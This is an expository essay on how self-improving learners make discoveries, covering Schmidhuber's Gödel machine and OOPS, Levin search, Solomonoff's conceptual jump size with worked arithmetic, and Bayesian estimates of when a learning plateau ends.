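Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a learner that works on a task while searching for proofs that it should rewrite its own code. Its starting code includes axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself, the environment and the goal. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that switching now has a higher expected value than keeping its present code and continuing to search. Continuing to search includes every rewrite it might find later, so a small gain that would block a larger one does not qualify. This guarantee requires the axioms to be consistent.

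The wait for the first rewrite depends on the task and the axioms. It can be very long, but it may also be short. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that would double the speed of one of the machine's subroutines, which may be easy to prove worthwhile.

During a long plateau, an observer can work out quite precisely what the machine has ruled out. The proof searcher runs a Levin search over small programs that generate proofs. In phase i, a program with probability P gets 2ⁱ × P steps. If a program has a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and needs 1,000 steps to complete a proof, it fails in phase 29, where it gets 512 steps, and succeeds in phase 30, where it gets 1,024. The phases through 30 take about two billion steps in total. Unlike a random search, this one cannot find the proof sooner. An observer who knows the current phase therefore knows which programs have failed and how many steps each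 was given. These exclusions are not permanent, because a program may read inputs that change and succeed after failing earlier.

The searcher also clears its workspace before each attempt. It can reuse successful methods once it has found a first proof, but until then failed attempts help only by eliminating the possibilities that take less computation.

Some plateaus never end. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine may therefore be unable to prove that a useful change is an improvement, and so will not adopt it. Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much in such a case either. But people often adopt a change because it works in tests, and his own 1994 learner accepted changes this way. A Gödel machine may also delete its own proof searcher if the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action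 as fast as possible, making its plateau permanent.

In 2013, Bas Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group, was working on an implementation. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, he said that he had solved the technical problem of letting a program inspect itself at any moment, but was still encoding the rules by which the system runs in a form that it could reason about. He expected that Löb's theorem might be an obstacle. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness, which makes it hard for the machine to certify a successor that reasons from the same axioms. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-improving systems have since given up such proofs and judge their changes by statistical estimates and tests.

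## Measuring a step by the search it costs: conceptual jump size

A four-cell program could be almost certain to turn up in Schmidhuber's learner or practically out of reach, depending on the learner's bias. Solomonoff's conceptual jump size (CJS) expresses this difference as a number. For a program that solves a given problem,

CJS = T/P.

T is the time it takes to generate the program, run it and check the result. P is the probability that the learner's present bias assigns to the program. CJS is therefore a length of time. If a program takes a thousandth of a second to test and has a probability of one in a million, its CJS is 1,000 seconds. The same program has a different CJS for a learner with a different bias, or for the same learner after its bias has shifted.

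P is often easier to work with in bits. An n-bit program has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of tossing n heads in a row with a fair coin. Each extra bit doubles the CJS, and ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand.

### Why time divided by probability

The ratio comes from Solomonoff's gambling house example. A gambler should start with the likeliest bet if all bets cost the same, but not necessarily if prices differ. Suppose one bet costs $10 and wins half the time, while another costs $1 and wins one time in ten. Starting with the $10 bet costs $10.50 on average, because half the time the gambler loses and also has to buy the $1 bet. Starting with the $1 bet costs $10.00 on average, because nine times in ten the gambler also has to buy the $10 bet. The $1 bet should go first because it offers a 10% chance of winning per dollar, compared with 5% for the $10 bet.

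Solomonoff stated a general theorem that a gambler who always picks the bet with the highest probability of winning per dollar spends the least on average before winning. Applied to a learner that spends computing time on programs instead of money on bets, the theorem implies that it should test programs in order of increasing T/P, where T is the time needed to test a program and P is the probability that it succeeds.

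A learner can't follow this rule directly, because it doesn't know in advance how long each program will run, and some programs never stop. Levin search approximates the order without this knowledge.

### Levin search by hand

The search has three steps:

1. Choose a small budget of B time steps.
2. Run every program from its beginning for at most P × B steps.
3. Stop if a program solves the problem. Otherwise, double B and return to step 2.

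Suppose a learner has only five programs. A (probability 1/2) runs forever. B (1/4) stops after 3 steps with a wrong answer. C (1/8) solves the problem in 5 steps, and D (1/16) solves it in 2. E (1/16) runs forever. The CJS is 5 ÷ (1/8) = 40 steps for C and 2 ÷ (1/16) = 32 steps for D. The table shows how many steps each program runs in each round.

| Budget | A | B | C | D | E | Steps used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
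| 4 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 7 |
| 16 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 32 | 16 | 3 | 4 | 2 (solves) | – | 25 |

The search finishes after 50 steps. It finds D first, although C is twice as likely, because D is more than twice as fast. Program A uses 30 of the 50 steps but can't block the search.

The probabilities add up to no more than 1, so no round can use more than its budget. Each budget is double the one before, so all the rounds together use less than twice the last budget. D gets enough time as soon as the budget reaches its CJS of 32, so the search had to finish in fewer than 64 steps.

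The last budget does not always match the CJS so closely. If D also gave a wrong answer, the round with a budget of 32 would fail after 27 steps, and C would solve the problem 40 steps into the next round. The total would be 92 steps, or 2.3 times C's CJS. In the worst case, the last budget is almost twice the CJS and the total is almost four times the CJS. Solomonoff's 1986 paper and Özkural's *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2013) both give the limit as twice the CJS. Solomonoff's working notes *LevinSearch79* (1979) arrive at the factor of two by treating the last budget as roughly equal to the CJS. The difference between two and four hardly matters because the CJS can vary by many powers of ten.

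Another version of the search runs all the programs side by side and needs no more than T/P, but it takes far more memory.

### How the ratio got its name

Levin published his search method in 1973 and proved that it takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best method needs, though the constant may be enormous. In a 1997 memoir that Grace Solomonoff quotes, Ray Solomonoff recalled that before he met Levin he used T/P as a rough estimate of how long a search would take, but "had no proof that it was achievable". Levin's method achieved it. Solomonoff later showed that this search is close to the best possible if it is blind, meaning the learner has only its probabilities to guide it.

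Solomonoff called the ratio "Conceptual Jump Size" in his notes of September 1985, but his 1986 paper explains it without naming it. Schmidhuber credited the term to a 1990 paper.

The name "conceptual jump size" draws a loose analogy with human problem solving, since nobody can list the methods a Pac-Man player might try or say how likely each one is. Grace Solomonoff says that nobody knows how a player's sudden jump occurs, and that a player has learned a new method only if it stays in memory, where it may lead to the next level.

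### Why the order of discoveries matters

Suppose a solution takes 40 bits to describe. A learner with no other information needs about 2⁴⁰ trials, or 1.1 trillion, to find it. Now suppose the solution consists of two 20-bit halves, and the first half solves an easier problem by itself, so the learner can find it first and then reuse it with almost no further search. Each half takes about 2²⁰ trials, or roughly a million. Because the learner finds the halves separately, their trial counts add instead of multiplying, and the total is about 2.1 million.

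| Division of the 40 bits | Trials | Time at a million trials per second |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 30, then 10 | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes |
| 20, then 20 | 2.1 million | 2 seconds |
| Four steps of 10 | 4,096 | 0.004 seconds |

The largest step takes nearly all of the search time. When the 40 bits divide into steps of 30 and 10, the smaller step takes about a thousandth of a second of the 18 minutes.

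To reduce the search this way, the learner must be able to tell when it has found the first half. If the first half brings no reward by itself, the learner has to guess all 40 bits together. It must also store what it found, or the second problem will require 40 bits again. Picking out a stored piece also takes bits. If the learner has stored 1,024 pieces and considers them equally likely, picking out the right one takes 10 bits. The second step then takes 30 bits instead of 20, and the total rises from 2.1 million trials to more than a billion.

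Solomonoff concluded in 1979 that a large body of problems is usually "TransComputable", or beyond any feasible computation, unless someone divides it into small problems and puts them in a suitable order. He wanted each solution to be about 10 bits away from the previous ones, or perhaps 20, so that finding it would take about a thousand to a million trials.

### Training sequences

A training sequence is a list of problems in order of increasing difficulty. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff stressed the idea in an early report called *An Inductive Inference Machine*. In *A system for machine learning based on algorithmic probability* (1989), he started with a machine that had a small set of concepts and planned to bring it to a high level of skill with such a sequence.

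The trainer can calculate the CJS of the next problem beforehand and insert an easier one if the jump is too large. Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* describes two ways to build the list of problems. The trainer can start with problems that the machine's basic instructions solve easily, then create harder problems whose solutions combine the earlier ones. The trainer can also start with a hard problem that has a known solution, break that solution into simpler functions, and invent a problem for each. The trainer repeats this until only basic instructions remain, then presents the problems in reverse order.

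Solomonoff gave an example from arithmetic. The machine is given "35, 41, +" and has to produce 76. It builds its programs from seven symbols, three for the items it is given and four for the arithmetic operations. At first all seven are equally likely, so the program "first item, second item, add" has a probability of 1/7³, or one in 343. After enough examples, the machine learns that its solutions always begin with the first two items. That leaves a choice between four operations, so the right program has a probability of about one in four if the operations are equally common. Once the machine also learns that the third item determines the operation, the right program is almost certain. The conceptual jump size has fallen from 343 times the test time to little more than the test time.

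In a good training sequence, P should keep rising for the problems still to come, and Solomonoff proposed this rise as a rough measure of the rate of learning. In his example, a program that takes a microsecond to test and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ has a CJS of 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. If the machine finds enough regularity in its earlier solutions to halve the length of its descriptions, the probability rises to 10⁻⁸ and the CJS falls to 100 seconds.

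According to a formula Özkural derived, an earlier solution can speed up the search for a later one by a factor of up to 2ᴵ, where I is the number of bits of information the two solutions share. The time taken to update the probabilities reduces this gain. In his experiment, a learner solved six simple problems in 245 seconds when it updated its probabilities after each one, compared with 7,150 seconds when it did not. For the problem of computing a number's fourth power, the learner squared twice, reusing code from an earlier solution. Updating made this search 272 times as fast, a gain of about 8 bits.

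A trainer can build such a sequence only from solutions they already know. Grace Solomonoff's notes include Alex Solomonoff's suggestion for reaching discoveries that nobody has made yet. The machine could run short searches on all the data available, keep the few regularities it found, and use them as its own training sequence. He expected this to be very slow.

Rewards for partial success can also partly replace a trainer by dividing a task into smaller steps. In Schmidhuber's thirty-variable task, for example, the learner could earn more by getting one more variable right. Schmidhuber noted that any task with a reward divides up in this way, because the learner can first find actions that earn a little and then actions that earn more. This doesn't help if the reward comes only at the end, as in the maze, because the learner then has to make the first jump in one go.

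### Revolutions and evolutions in bits

The arithmetic above explains why a high-CJS revolution comes after a plateau, and why low-CJS evolutionary steps then follow in a burst. Suppose a 30-bit discovery makes possible five more discoveries of 10 bits each. At a million trials per second, the learner makes no progress for about 18 minutes and then makes five improvements in about five milliseconds.

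The difference in CJS can be less extreme. In the maze with clean inputs, the wait for the record that ended the plateau was about eleven times as long as the average wait for the next five records. If waiting times were proportional to CJS, this ratio would mean a difference of only three and a half bits. This estimate is very rough, because a single waiting time depends heavily on luck.

CJS captures only part of what Schmidhuber meant by a revolution, which must also make later steps easier to find. Measuring this requires comparing the CJS of a later step before and after the discovery. In the 40-bit example, finding the first half reduces the search for the full solution from 2⁴⁰ trials to 2²⁰, a factor of about a million. Another discovery might take just as many trials but make no later step easier to find, so the plateau would end with a single new record and a new plateau would follow.

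### Search cost and performance gain

The formula for CJS does not include how much performance improves. Suppose a learner has a program that is correct except for one instruction. Choosing the right replacement from 19 possibilities takes a little over four bits, yet it may turn a program that earns nothing into one that solves the whole task. Conversely, a learner already close to the 14-step minimum in the maze might need a long and improbable program to save one more step.

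The same maze run suggests that a harder discovery can bring a smaller improvement. The record that ended the plateau shortened the best trip by 10 steps, while the last record of the burst shortened it by 18 after a wait only about a fourteenth as long. This comparison uses waiting times as a measure of difficulty rather than calculated jump sizes.

For the same reason, the next step may have major consequences even if its CJS is small. Anyone worried about sudden performance jumps needs a separate estimate of what the system could do after each step.

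### What the number depends on

The choice of programming language has a large effect on CJS. A program's length in one universal language differs from its length in another by at most the length of a translator. But CJS grows exponentially with program length, so a 30-bit translator can change it by a factor of a billion.

In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber point out that a 50-bit solution slows Levin search down by a factor of about 10¹⁵. They propose giving short codes to powerful instructions that suit the problem, which makes the language less general. In one test, the search had to determine whether any assignment of true and false values made a given logical formula true. The language gave a third of the computing time to a slow solver that could handle every formula. Another third went to the first run of a fast solver that never stopped if no such assignment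 existed, and the rest went to further runs of the fast solver with different random numbers. The slow solver therefore had a probability of 1/3 and a CJS of three times its running time. The language already contained most of the knowledge needed to solve the problem. In a general-purpose language, the slow solver's code would be thousands of bits long, and no search would ever find it.

The formula also applies to only one kind of search. Schmidhuber noted that his 1994 learner, unlike Levin search, had no built-in preference for short programs. If a learner draws programs at random with a fixed bias, it needs 1/P attempts on average, but each attempt takes the average time of all its runs rather than T. The wait has no upper limit and exceeds the average about 37% of the time. In a self-improving learner, P may change during the plateau, so a CJS calculated at the start may be far too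 high or too low by the end.

CJS may greatly overestimate the search needed by a learner that can learn from near misses. Suppose there are 40 switches and only one correct setting. A learner told only whether the whole setting is correct has 2⁴⁰ possibilities to search. If the score shows how many switches are correct, the learner can flip them one at a time, keep each change that helps, and finish within 41 trials. Solomonoff's claim that Levin search is close to the best possible applies to blind search, not to search guided by such a score.

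An observer can calculate CJS only for a known or guessed solution. Solomonoff defined it for the solution the trainer knows and called it an upper bound because the machine may find a better one. An observer who has saved the earlier probabilities can calculate the CJS of a discovery afterwards. The published figures from Schmidhuber's later work on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle make this possible for a real run.

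### What an observer can still calculate

An observer with access to the learner's probabilities can calculate the CJS of a guessed solution, such as a textbook method or one that another system has used on the same task. Suppose the other system's method takes 35 bits under the learner's present bias and a millisecond to test. Its CJS is then about 400 days on one machine, or under ten hours on a thousand machines that share the search. If the learner runs a Levin search, this gives an approximate latest date for solving the task, because the search may find a solution with a smaller CJS first. The observer cannot make this estimate for a method they have not thought of.

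The observer can also repeat the calculation for the same solution throughout a plateau. If the solution's jump size falls from 35 bits to 28, finding it takes 1/128 as much search, even though the record has not changed. The solution should stay hidden from the learner, or the learner may copy it.

As with the Gödel machine's proof search, an observer can learn from failure. If a round of Levin search with budget B fails, every solution has a CJS greater than B, unless a program would behave differently on a second run. In a 1984 note, Solomonoff raised the separate question of how likely the next stretch of searching is to succeed.

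Faster computers shorten T. Solomonoff calculated in 1979 that if computing power per dollar doubled every three years, a thousandfold speed-up, worth ten bits, would take thirty years. He later wrote in his abstracts that faster hardware had made training sequences much easier to design because the machine could make larger jumps between problems. But he warned against giving hard problems to badly trained machines, since success might then owe more to the hardware than to learning. A system may therefore leave a plateau because it has more computing power, without any change in its bias.

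*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) applies Levin's guarantees to language models, which can encode probability distributions over programs. Here, P would be the probability that the model writes a particular program. Anyone who can see the probability of each successive token can calculate P by multiplying them. P understates the model's chance of solving the problem, because many other programs may also solve it.

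Solomonoff expected that trainers would eventually be unable to understand a very intelligent machine well enough to calculate any CJS. He advised them to then treat it like a human student, noting which problems it finds easy or hard, inferring which functions it has learned, and choosing the next problems accordingly.

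## A worked example with numbers: learning the Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) describes OOPS, a program that solved sixty tasks in a row in about four days. He published the times of the main successes, the programs that OOPS found and the probabilities of their instructions, which is enough to estimate the conceptual jump size (CJS) of a real discovery.

### How OOPS reuses its solutions

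OOPS runs a Levin search for each task in a sequence. When it finds a program that solves the current task, it freezes that program. Nothing can change the frozen code, but later programs can call it, or copy it and edit the copy.

For each new task, OOPS divides its time equally between two searches. One adds instructions to the end of the latest successful program and tests the result only on the new task, because the program finishes the old tasks before it reaches the added instructions. The other tests fresh programs, which must solve every task so far.

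OOPS runs each program while still building it, so a program's first instructions can change the probabilities of the instructions that follow. One instruction, boostq, raises the probability of every instruction that appears in a chosen frozen program. The change lasts only while OOPS tests the program that ran boostq and its continuations, and the outer search procedure never changes.

If some program solves the task in k steps and has probability P, OOPS finds a solution within 8k/P steps, ignoring hardware overhead. The 8 is the product of three factors of two, which come from dividing the time between two searches, doubling the time limit, and undoing the effects of failed programs.

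### Sixty tasks in four days

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. A short recursive program can solve every case by moving all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, and then moving the others on top of it. OOPS got no credit for partial solutions.

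At first, Schmidhuber gave OOPS the puzzle directly. After a week on an ordinary PC, it had not solved any case with more than three disks. He then had it start with an easier series of tasks. Given a number n, OOPS had to write n ones followed by n twos, for each n from 1 to 30. After that it had to solve the puzzle for 1 to 30 disks.

| Steps so far | Tasks solved | What OOPS found |
|---|---|---|
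| 480,000 | 1 | a program for n = 1 |
| 10 million | 2 | an extension of that program |
| 100 million | 3 | a further extension |
| 2.85 billion | 4 | a further extension |
| 3 billion | 5 | a further extension |
| 30,665,044,953 | 6 | a fresh program that works for every n |
| 30,665,064,543 | 30 | nothing new; the same program solved 24 more tasks |
| 30,665,064,995 | 31 | a one-instruction program for one disk |
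| 260 billion | 32 | a fresh program for one and two disks |
| 541 billion | 33 | a fresh program that works for any number of disks |
| 679 billion | 60 | nothing new; the same program solved 27 more tasks |

The search succeeded only nine times in the whole run. The other 51 tasks needed no new program.

### What the count of solved tasks would have predicted

Suppose an observer could see only how many tasks OOPS had solved. At 3 billion steps, less than an hour into the run, it had solved five, each at about nine times the step count of the one before, on average. From this pattern, the observer would have expected the sixth success at about 27 billion steps and the seventh at about 240 billion. The sixth came at 30.7 billion, close to the forecast, but the next 24 came within 20,000 steps, or about 20 milliseconds.

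With 31 tasks solved, the same observer might have expected OOPS, at its recent pace, to finish the other 29 in a fraction of a second. At the average pace of the run so far, about one task per billion steps, they would have taken another 29 billion steps. The next task alone took 229 billion steps, more than seven times as many as the whole run up to then.

At 260 billion steps, an observer who now expected each task to take as long as the last would have forecast another 6.4 trillion steps, or more than five weeks. The next success took 281 billion steps, again not far from the forecast for a single task. But OOPS then solved all the remaining tasks, finishing two and a half days after the observer made the forecast.

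In two of these three cases, the observer would have been roughly right about when the next success would come but badly wrong about how many would follow. The observer could not have told from the count whether a success came from a program for one case or for all cases.

The last 27 tasks took 138 billion steps, although OOPS already had the program it needed. Running this program on 30 disks took 33 billion steps, and the running time roughly doubles with each extra disk. At that rate, the cases from 4 to 20 disks would have taken about a minute, and the last ten most of a day. The number of solved tasks would therefore have risen steeply and then flattened, even though the search was over. The journal version of *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004) reports that the entire run, including all the searching, took about 20 times as long as solving the 30-disk case once.

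### What the earlier solution was worth

The program that solved the puzzle for any number of disks has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions in the second frozen program, the general solver for the ones and twos, and contain no part of the solution themselves.

Each of the language's 73 instructions starts with a weight of 1, and boosting an instruction adds 73 to its weight. An instruction's probability is its weight divided by the total weight. Schmidhuber had boosted six instructions in advance, which made the total 73 + 6 × 73 = 511. Each boosted instruction had a probability of 74/511, or about 14%, and each of the others 1/511, or about 0.2%. When the program boosts five more instructions, the total rises to 876.

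| Instruction | What it does | Probability with the earlier solution | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | supplies the number 3 | 74/511 | not needed |
| dec | lowers it to 2 | 74/511 | not needed |
| boostq | boosts the instructions of frozen program 2 | 74/511 | not needed |
| defnp | begins a procedure that stops when no disks are left | 74/876 | 1/511 |
| c4 | swaps the roles of the spare and target pegs | 74/876 | 74/511 |
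| calltp | calls the procedure for one disk fewer | 74/876 | 1/511 |
| c3 | moves a disk | 74/876 | 74/511 |
| c5 | swaps the roles of the starting and spare pegs | 74/876 | 74/511 |
| calltp | calls the procedure again | 74/876 | 1/511 |
| endnp | ends the procedure and runs it | 74/876 | 1/511 |
| **All together** | | **9.3 × 10⁻¹¹** | **4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴** |

The earlier solution made the program about 2,100 times as likely, a gain of 11 bits. Schmidhuber put the speed-up at "1000 or so". His estimate is consistent with a comparison to a search in which all 73 instructions are equally likely, where the seven essential instructions together have a probability of 9 × 10⁻¹⁴.

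Having to draw the three opening instructions makes the program about 330 times less likely, but they make the other seven nearly 700,000 times as likely. Boosting the earlier solution helped only because Schmidhuber had made boostq and the number instructions more likely in advance. If all 73 instructions had started out equally likely, even the shortest way of boosting the earlier solution would have produced a program about fifty times less likely than the seven instructions alone, so OOPS would probably have done better to ignore that solution.

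The general solver for the ones and twos was therefore a revolution in Schmidhuber's sense. The count of solved tasks rose immediately with the 24 quick successes, but did not reflect the gain on the puzzle until 510 billion steps later.

### A conceptual jump size for the puzzle program

Schmidhuber did not publish a CJS for this program, but his figures allow a rough estimate. To count as a solution, the program had to solve the cases with one, two and three disks. It spent fewer than 50 steps on each case preparing its code, so at most 150 in total. On 30 disks, it took 33 billion steps for about 1.07 billion moves, or 31 steps per move. The three small cases need 1 + 3 + 7 = 11 moves, or about 340 steps. The whole test therefore took roughly 500 steps, and

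CJS ≈ 500 / (9.3 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 5 × 10¹² steps.

At two million steps per second, the estimated search would take about a month. The search for the three-disk task took 281 billion steps, or about a day and a half, a nineteenth of the estimate. Under Schmidhuber's guarantee of 8k/P steps, it could have taken up to about eight months.

The search was faster than its CJS because most programs made an error or stopped almost immediately, without using the time OOPS allowed them. Over the whole run, OOPS tested 94 billion complete and partial programs, averaging about seven steps each. CJS was therefore an upper limit on the search time, but about four bits too high.

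An observer who didn't know that OOPS could first make the solution more likely would have been much further off, even knowing the right solution and the exact probabilities. If the observer had calculated the CJS of the standard recursive solution from its seven essential instructions when OOPS began the puzzle, the result would have been about 10¹⁶ steps, or around 180 years. OOPS found the program within three days.

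### Successes that did not help

Earlier successes in the run did not always make later ones easier. Schmidhuber found that the search for the first general solver "did not at all profit" from the five tasks OOPS had already solved. OOPS had solved those by repeatedly extending one increasingly clumsy program. For the sixth, finding a fresh program of five instructions that solved all six cases was quicker than extending the old one again.

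Calculated as above, the probability of this five-instruction program was about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. It stayed the same from the first step until the burst, even at 3 billion steps, when OOPS had solved five tasks. The search only had to continue until its time limit was high enough.

The two-disk success at 260 billion steps did not contribute to the general puzzle solver either, because nothing in the solver's ten-instruction program refers to the two-disk program. The two-disk program was the less likely of the two, with a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but OOPS probably found it first because it takes far fewer steps to run. OOPS then began the search for the three-disk task at the smallest time limit, so it spent part of the next wait testing programs that had already failed.

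Schmidhuber also chose the sequence of tasks himself, after the direct attempt failed. He noted that OOPS does not invent easier tasks when given only one, and that a badly chosen sequence can take longer to solve than the final task alone. The run therefore shows how much time a useful earlier discovery can save, but not how likely a learner is to make one without a teacher.

### The largest step hardware allows

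A limit on computing power also limits the CJS of any discovery that a blind search can make. If a computer can carry out B operations and testing one candidate takes k operations, it can test B/k candidates. The largest step it can expect to make is therefore about

log₂ B − log₂ k bits.

Schmidhuber applied this idea to the physical limits of computation. By one estimate, a one-kilogram computer can perform at most about 10⁵¹ operations per second, so a computer with the mass of the sun could perform about 10⁸³ in a minute. He concluded that such a computer might find a 200-bit program that takes 10²⁰ steps to run, since the search requires about 10⁸⁰ operations. Finding a 300-bit program with the same running time requires about 10¹¹⁰ operations, which would take the same computer around 3 × 10²¹ years. He expected searches of this size to remain out of reach for centuries, because the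 speed of light limits how quickly anyone could gather more mass.

The same conversion works for today's largest training runs. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, reports a New York Times estimate that OpenAI used nearly 10²⁷ calculations to train its language model GPT-6 Astra. This is a budget of about 90 bits before accounting for the computation needed to test each candidate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), the run used 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, so each chip performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The table shows the largest blind step this budget allows.

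| Cost of testing one candidate | Largest step |
|---|---|
| a billion operations | 60 bits |
| one chip for a second | 40 bits |
| one chip for an hour | 28 bits |
| one chip for a day | 23 bits |
| 1,000 chips for a day | 13 bits |

Blind search for a better way to train large models is limited to small steps because each candidate takes so long to test. The limits in the table do not apply to what a model can learn during training, since training is not a blind search. Each example provides information about how to adjust the model, as the score did for the 40 switches.

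More hardware raises these figures slowly. Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects a future run on 400,000 chips, which would add two bits if it lasted equally long. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power behind the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 2.3 bits a year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they could perform around 5 × 10²⁹ operations in a year, only nine bits more than the training run for GPT-6 Astra.

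In the Hanoi run, reusing one five-instruction program gained 11 bits. Growth in computing power, at Epoch AI's rate, would take almost five years to provide the same gain.

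## Estimating the chance that a plateau ends

Conceptual jump size measures how much search is needed to find a known or guessed solution. An observer with no particular solution in mind needs the hazard rate instead, which is the chance that a plateau ends in the next unit of time, given that it has lasted until now. Estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how the next improvement will come about. For the maze plateau of 5.28 million steps in Schmidhuber's 1994 experiments, defensible assumptions give estimates from under 1% to 16% for the chance of a new record in the next million steps.

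### When the observer knows the hazard rate

Consider a learner with a frozen bias that can improve only by finding one particular four-cell program. Under the initial bias of Schmidhuber's thirty-variable task, each attempt has a chance of 1 in 130,321 of producing it, and a million steps allow 250,000 attempts. The chance that the program turns up in the next million steps is

1 − (1 − 1/130,321)²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 85%.

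If the learner fails for a million steps, its chance of improving in the next million is still 85%, because earlier draws do not affect later ones. The average remaining wait stays at about 520,000 steps, however long the learner has already waited. When the hazard rate is constant and known, the length of a plateau does not help predict how much longer it will last.

Observers rarely have such knowledge, because it requires the learner's probabilities and a complete list of the programs that would break the record, and both must stay fixed. A long plateau can also give an observer reason to doubt the rate they assumed. For example, if that rate were right, the chance of missing this program for 5.28 million steps would be about one in 25,000.

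### When the rate is constant but unknown

Most observers have to use the plateau itself to estimate the chance that it will end. The simplest model treats each time step as a trial with the same unknown chance p of ending the plateau. The observer starts with a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Its average over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing 1/(n + m + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that m more failures follow n failures. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is whatever remains:

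m / (n + m + 1).

After 5.28 million failures, the chance of a record is 1/6.28, or about 16%, in the next million steps, 50% in the next 5.28 million and 90% in the next 47.5 million. The estimate for the next million steps falls with each failure but never reaches zero. During the maze plateau, the formula would have given 50% after one million failures, 33% after two million and 25% after three million.

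Grace Solomonoff quotes a 1984 note in which Ray Solomonoff supposed that he had spent T₀ seconds trying to compress some data further without success. He asked whether the chance of success in the next t seconds was t/T₀, and wrote an alternative formula beside it. For short periods, t/T₀ is close to the estimate from the uniform prior. If t is a tenth of T₀, it gives 10%, compared with 9% from the formula above. It fails for longer periods because it reaches 100% when t equals T₀ and then exceeds it.

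A different argument gives the same 50% chance that the plateau ends within the next 5.28 million steps. An observer who arrives at a random moment during a plateau is equally likely to be in its first or second half, so there is an even chance that the plateau ends before its current length doubles. The argument fails if the observer notices the plateau only because it has become remarkably long.

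The uniform prior also gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. In the maze, success on the first step is impossible because a record requires a complete trip of at least 14 steps. After millions of failures this mistake hardly affects the answer, but the choice of prior still does. The Jeffreys prior, another common way to express ignorance, gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1. With it, the chance of a record in the next million steps of the maze plateau falls from 16% to about 8%.

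The formula also gives only the chance of the next success, not how many will follow it. After the Towers of Hanoi learner solved its sixth task, it solved the next 24 within 20,000 steps, and nothing in its earlier waiting times indicated that it would.

### Spreading belief over the size of the next step

A uniform prior on p suits a search through programs poorly. It gives half its weight to chances above one in two and hardly any to chances below one in a billion, but the jump size of an undiscovered program can easily vary by many powers of ten. An observer can instead spread their belief evenly over the number of bits in the next solution.

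Suppose a learner tests a million programs a second and has spent about 18 minutes searching programs of up to 30 bits without finding a solution. An observer believes that the next solution has between 31 and 60 bits, with each size equally likely. Each extra bit doubles the search time, so the next doubling covers one size and has a 1 in 30 chance of success. If it fails, 29 sizes remain and the following doubling has a 1 in 29 chance. The chance per doubling rises as the search continues, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the chance per day falls.

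| Search time so far | Sizes already ruled out | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Chance of success in the next day | Same chance with a uniform prior on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | up to 30 bits | 3.3% | 21% | 99% |
| 1 day | up to 36 bits | 4.2% | 4.2% | 50% |
| 1 year | up to 44 bits | 6.6% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 100 years | up to 51 bits | 12% | 0.0005% | 0.003% |

The two priors differ by a factor of about ten in most of the table. This is because an observer with the uniform prior on p expects the solution to lie just beyond what the search has already covered, while one who spreads belief over sizes thinks it could lie anywhere up to 60 bits. For the maze learner, going from 5.28 million to 6.28 million steps is a quarter of a doubling. An observer who thought its next record could lie anywhere within the next 30 doublings would therefore have given it a chance of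 about 0.8% in those million steps.

These estimates depend heavily on the upper limit of 60 bits. If the observer raised it to 90 bits, the first doubling would have a 1 in 60 chance of success. The observer can also allow for the possibility that no better solution exists. If they initially give this a 50% chance and spread the other 50% over the 30 sizes, then after a year of failed search, the chance that no solution exists within the range rises to about 66%, and the chance of success in the next year is 2.2% instead of 6.6%. The plateau is only weak evidence of a limit, because a year of searching at this speed leaves half of the sizes untested.

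### How hard the problem looked at the start

Both priors express ignorance, but an observer usually has some idea how long such improvements take. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson developed a way to include this knowledge to estimate when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

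Davidson began with the uniform prior and counted each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field of AI took shape, as a failed trial. With 64 failures by 2020, the formula gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance of success in the next 16 years. Davidson considered this far too high. The same prior implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The results also depend on the arbitrary length of a trial. The chance for the first ten years is 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials.

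His remedy was to choose the chance of success on the first trial from experience with similar projects. Suppose this chance is 1/N. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v),

where v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson called v the number of "virtual successes", as if the observer had already seen v successes before the first trial. He favoured values between 0.5 and 1. With v = 1, the chance of success within the next m trials is m/(N − 1 + n + m). The uniform prior is the special case where N = 2.

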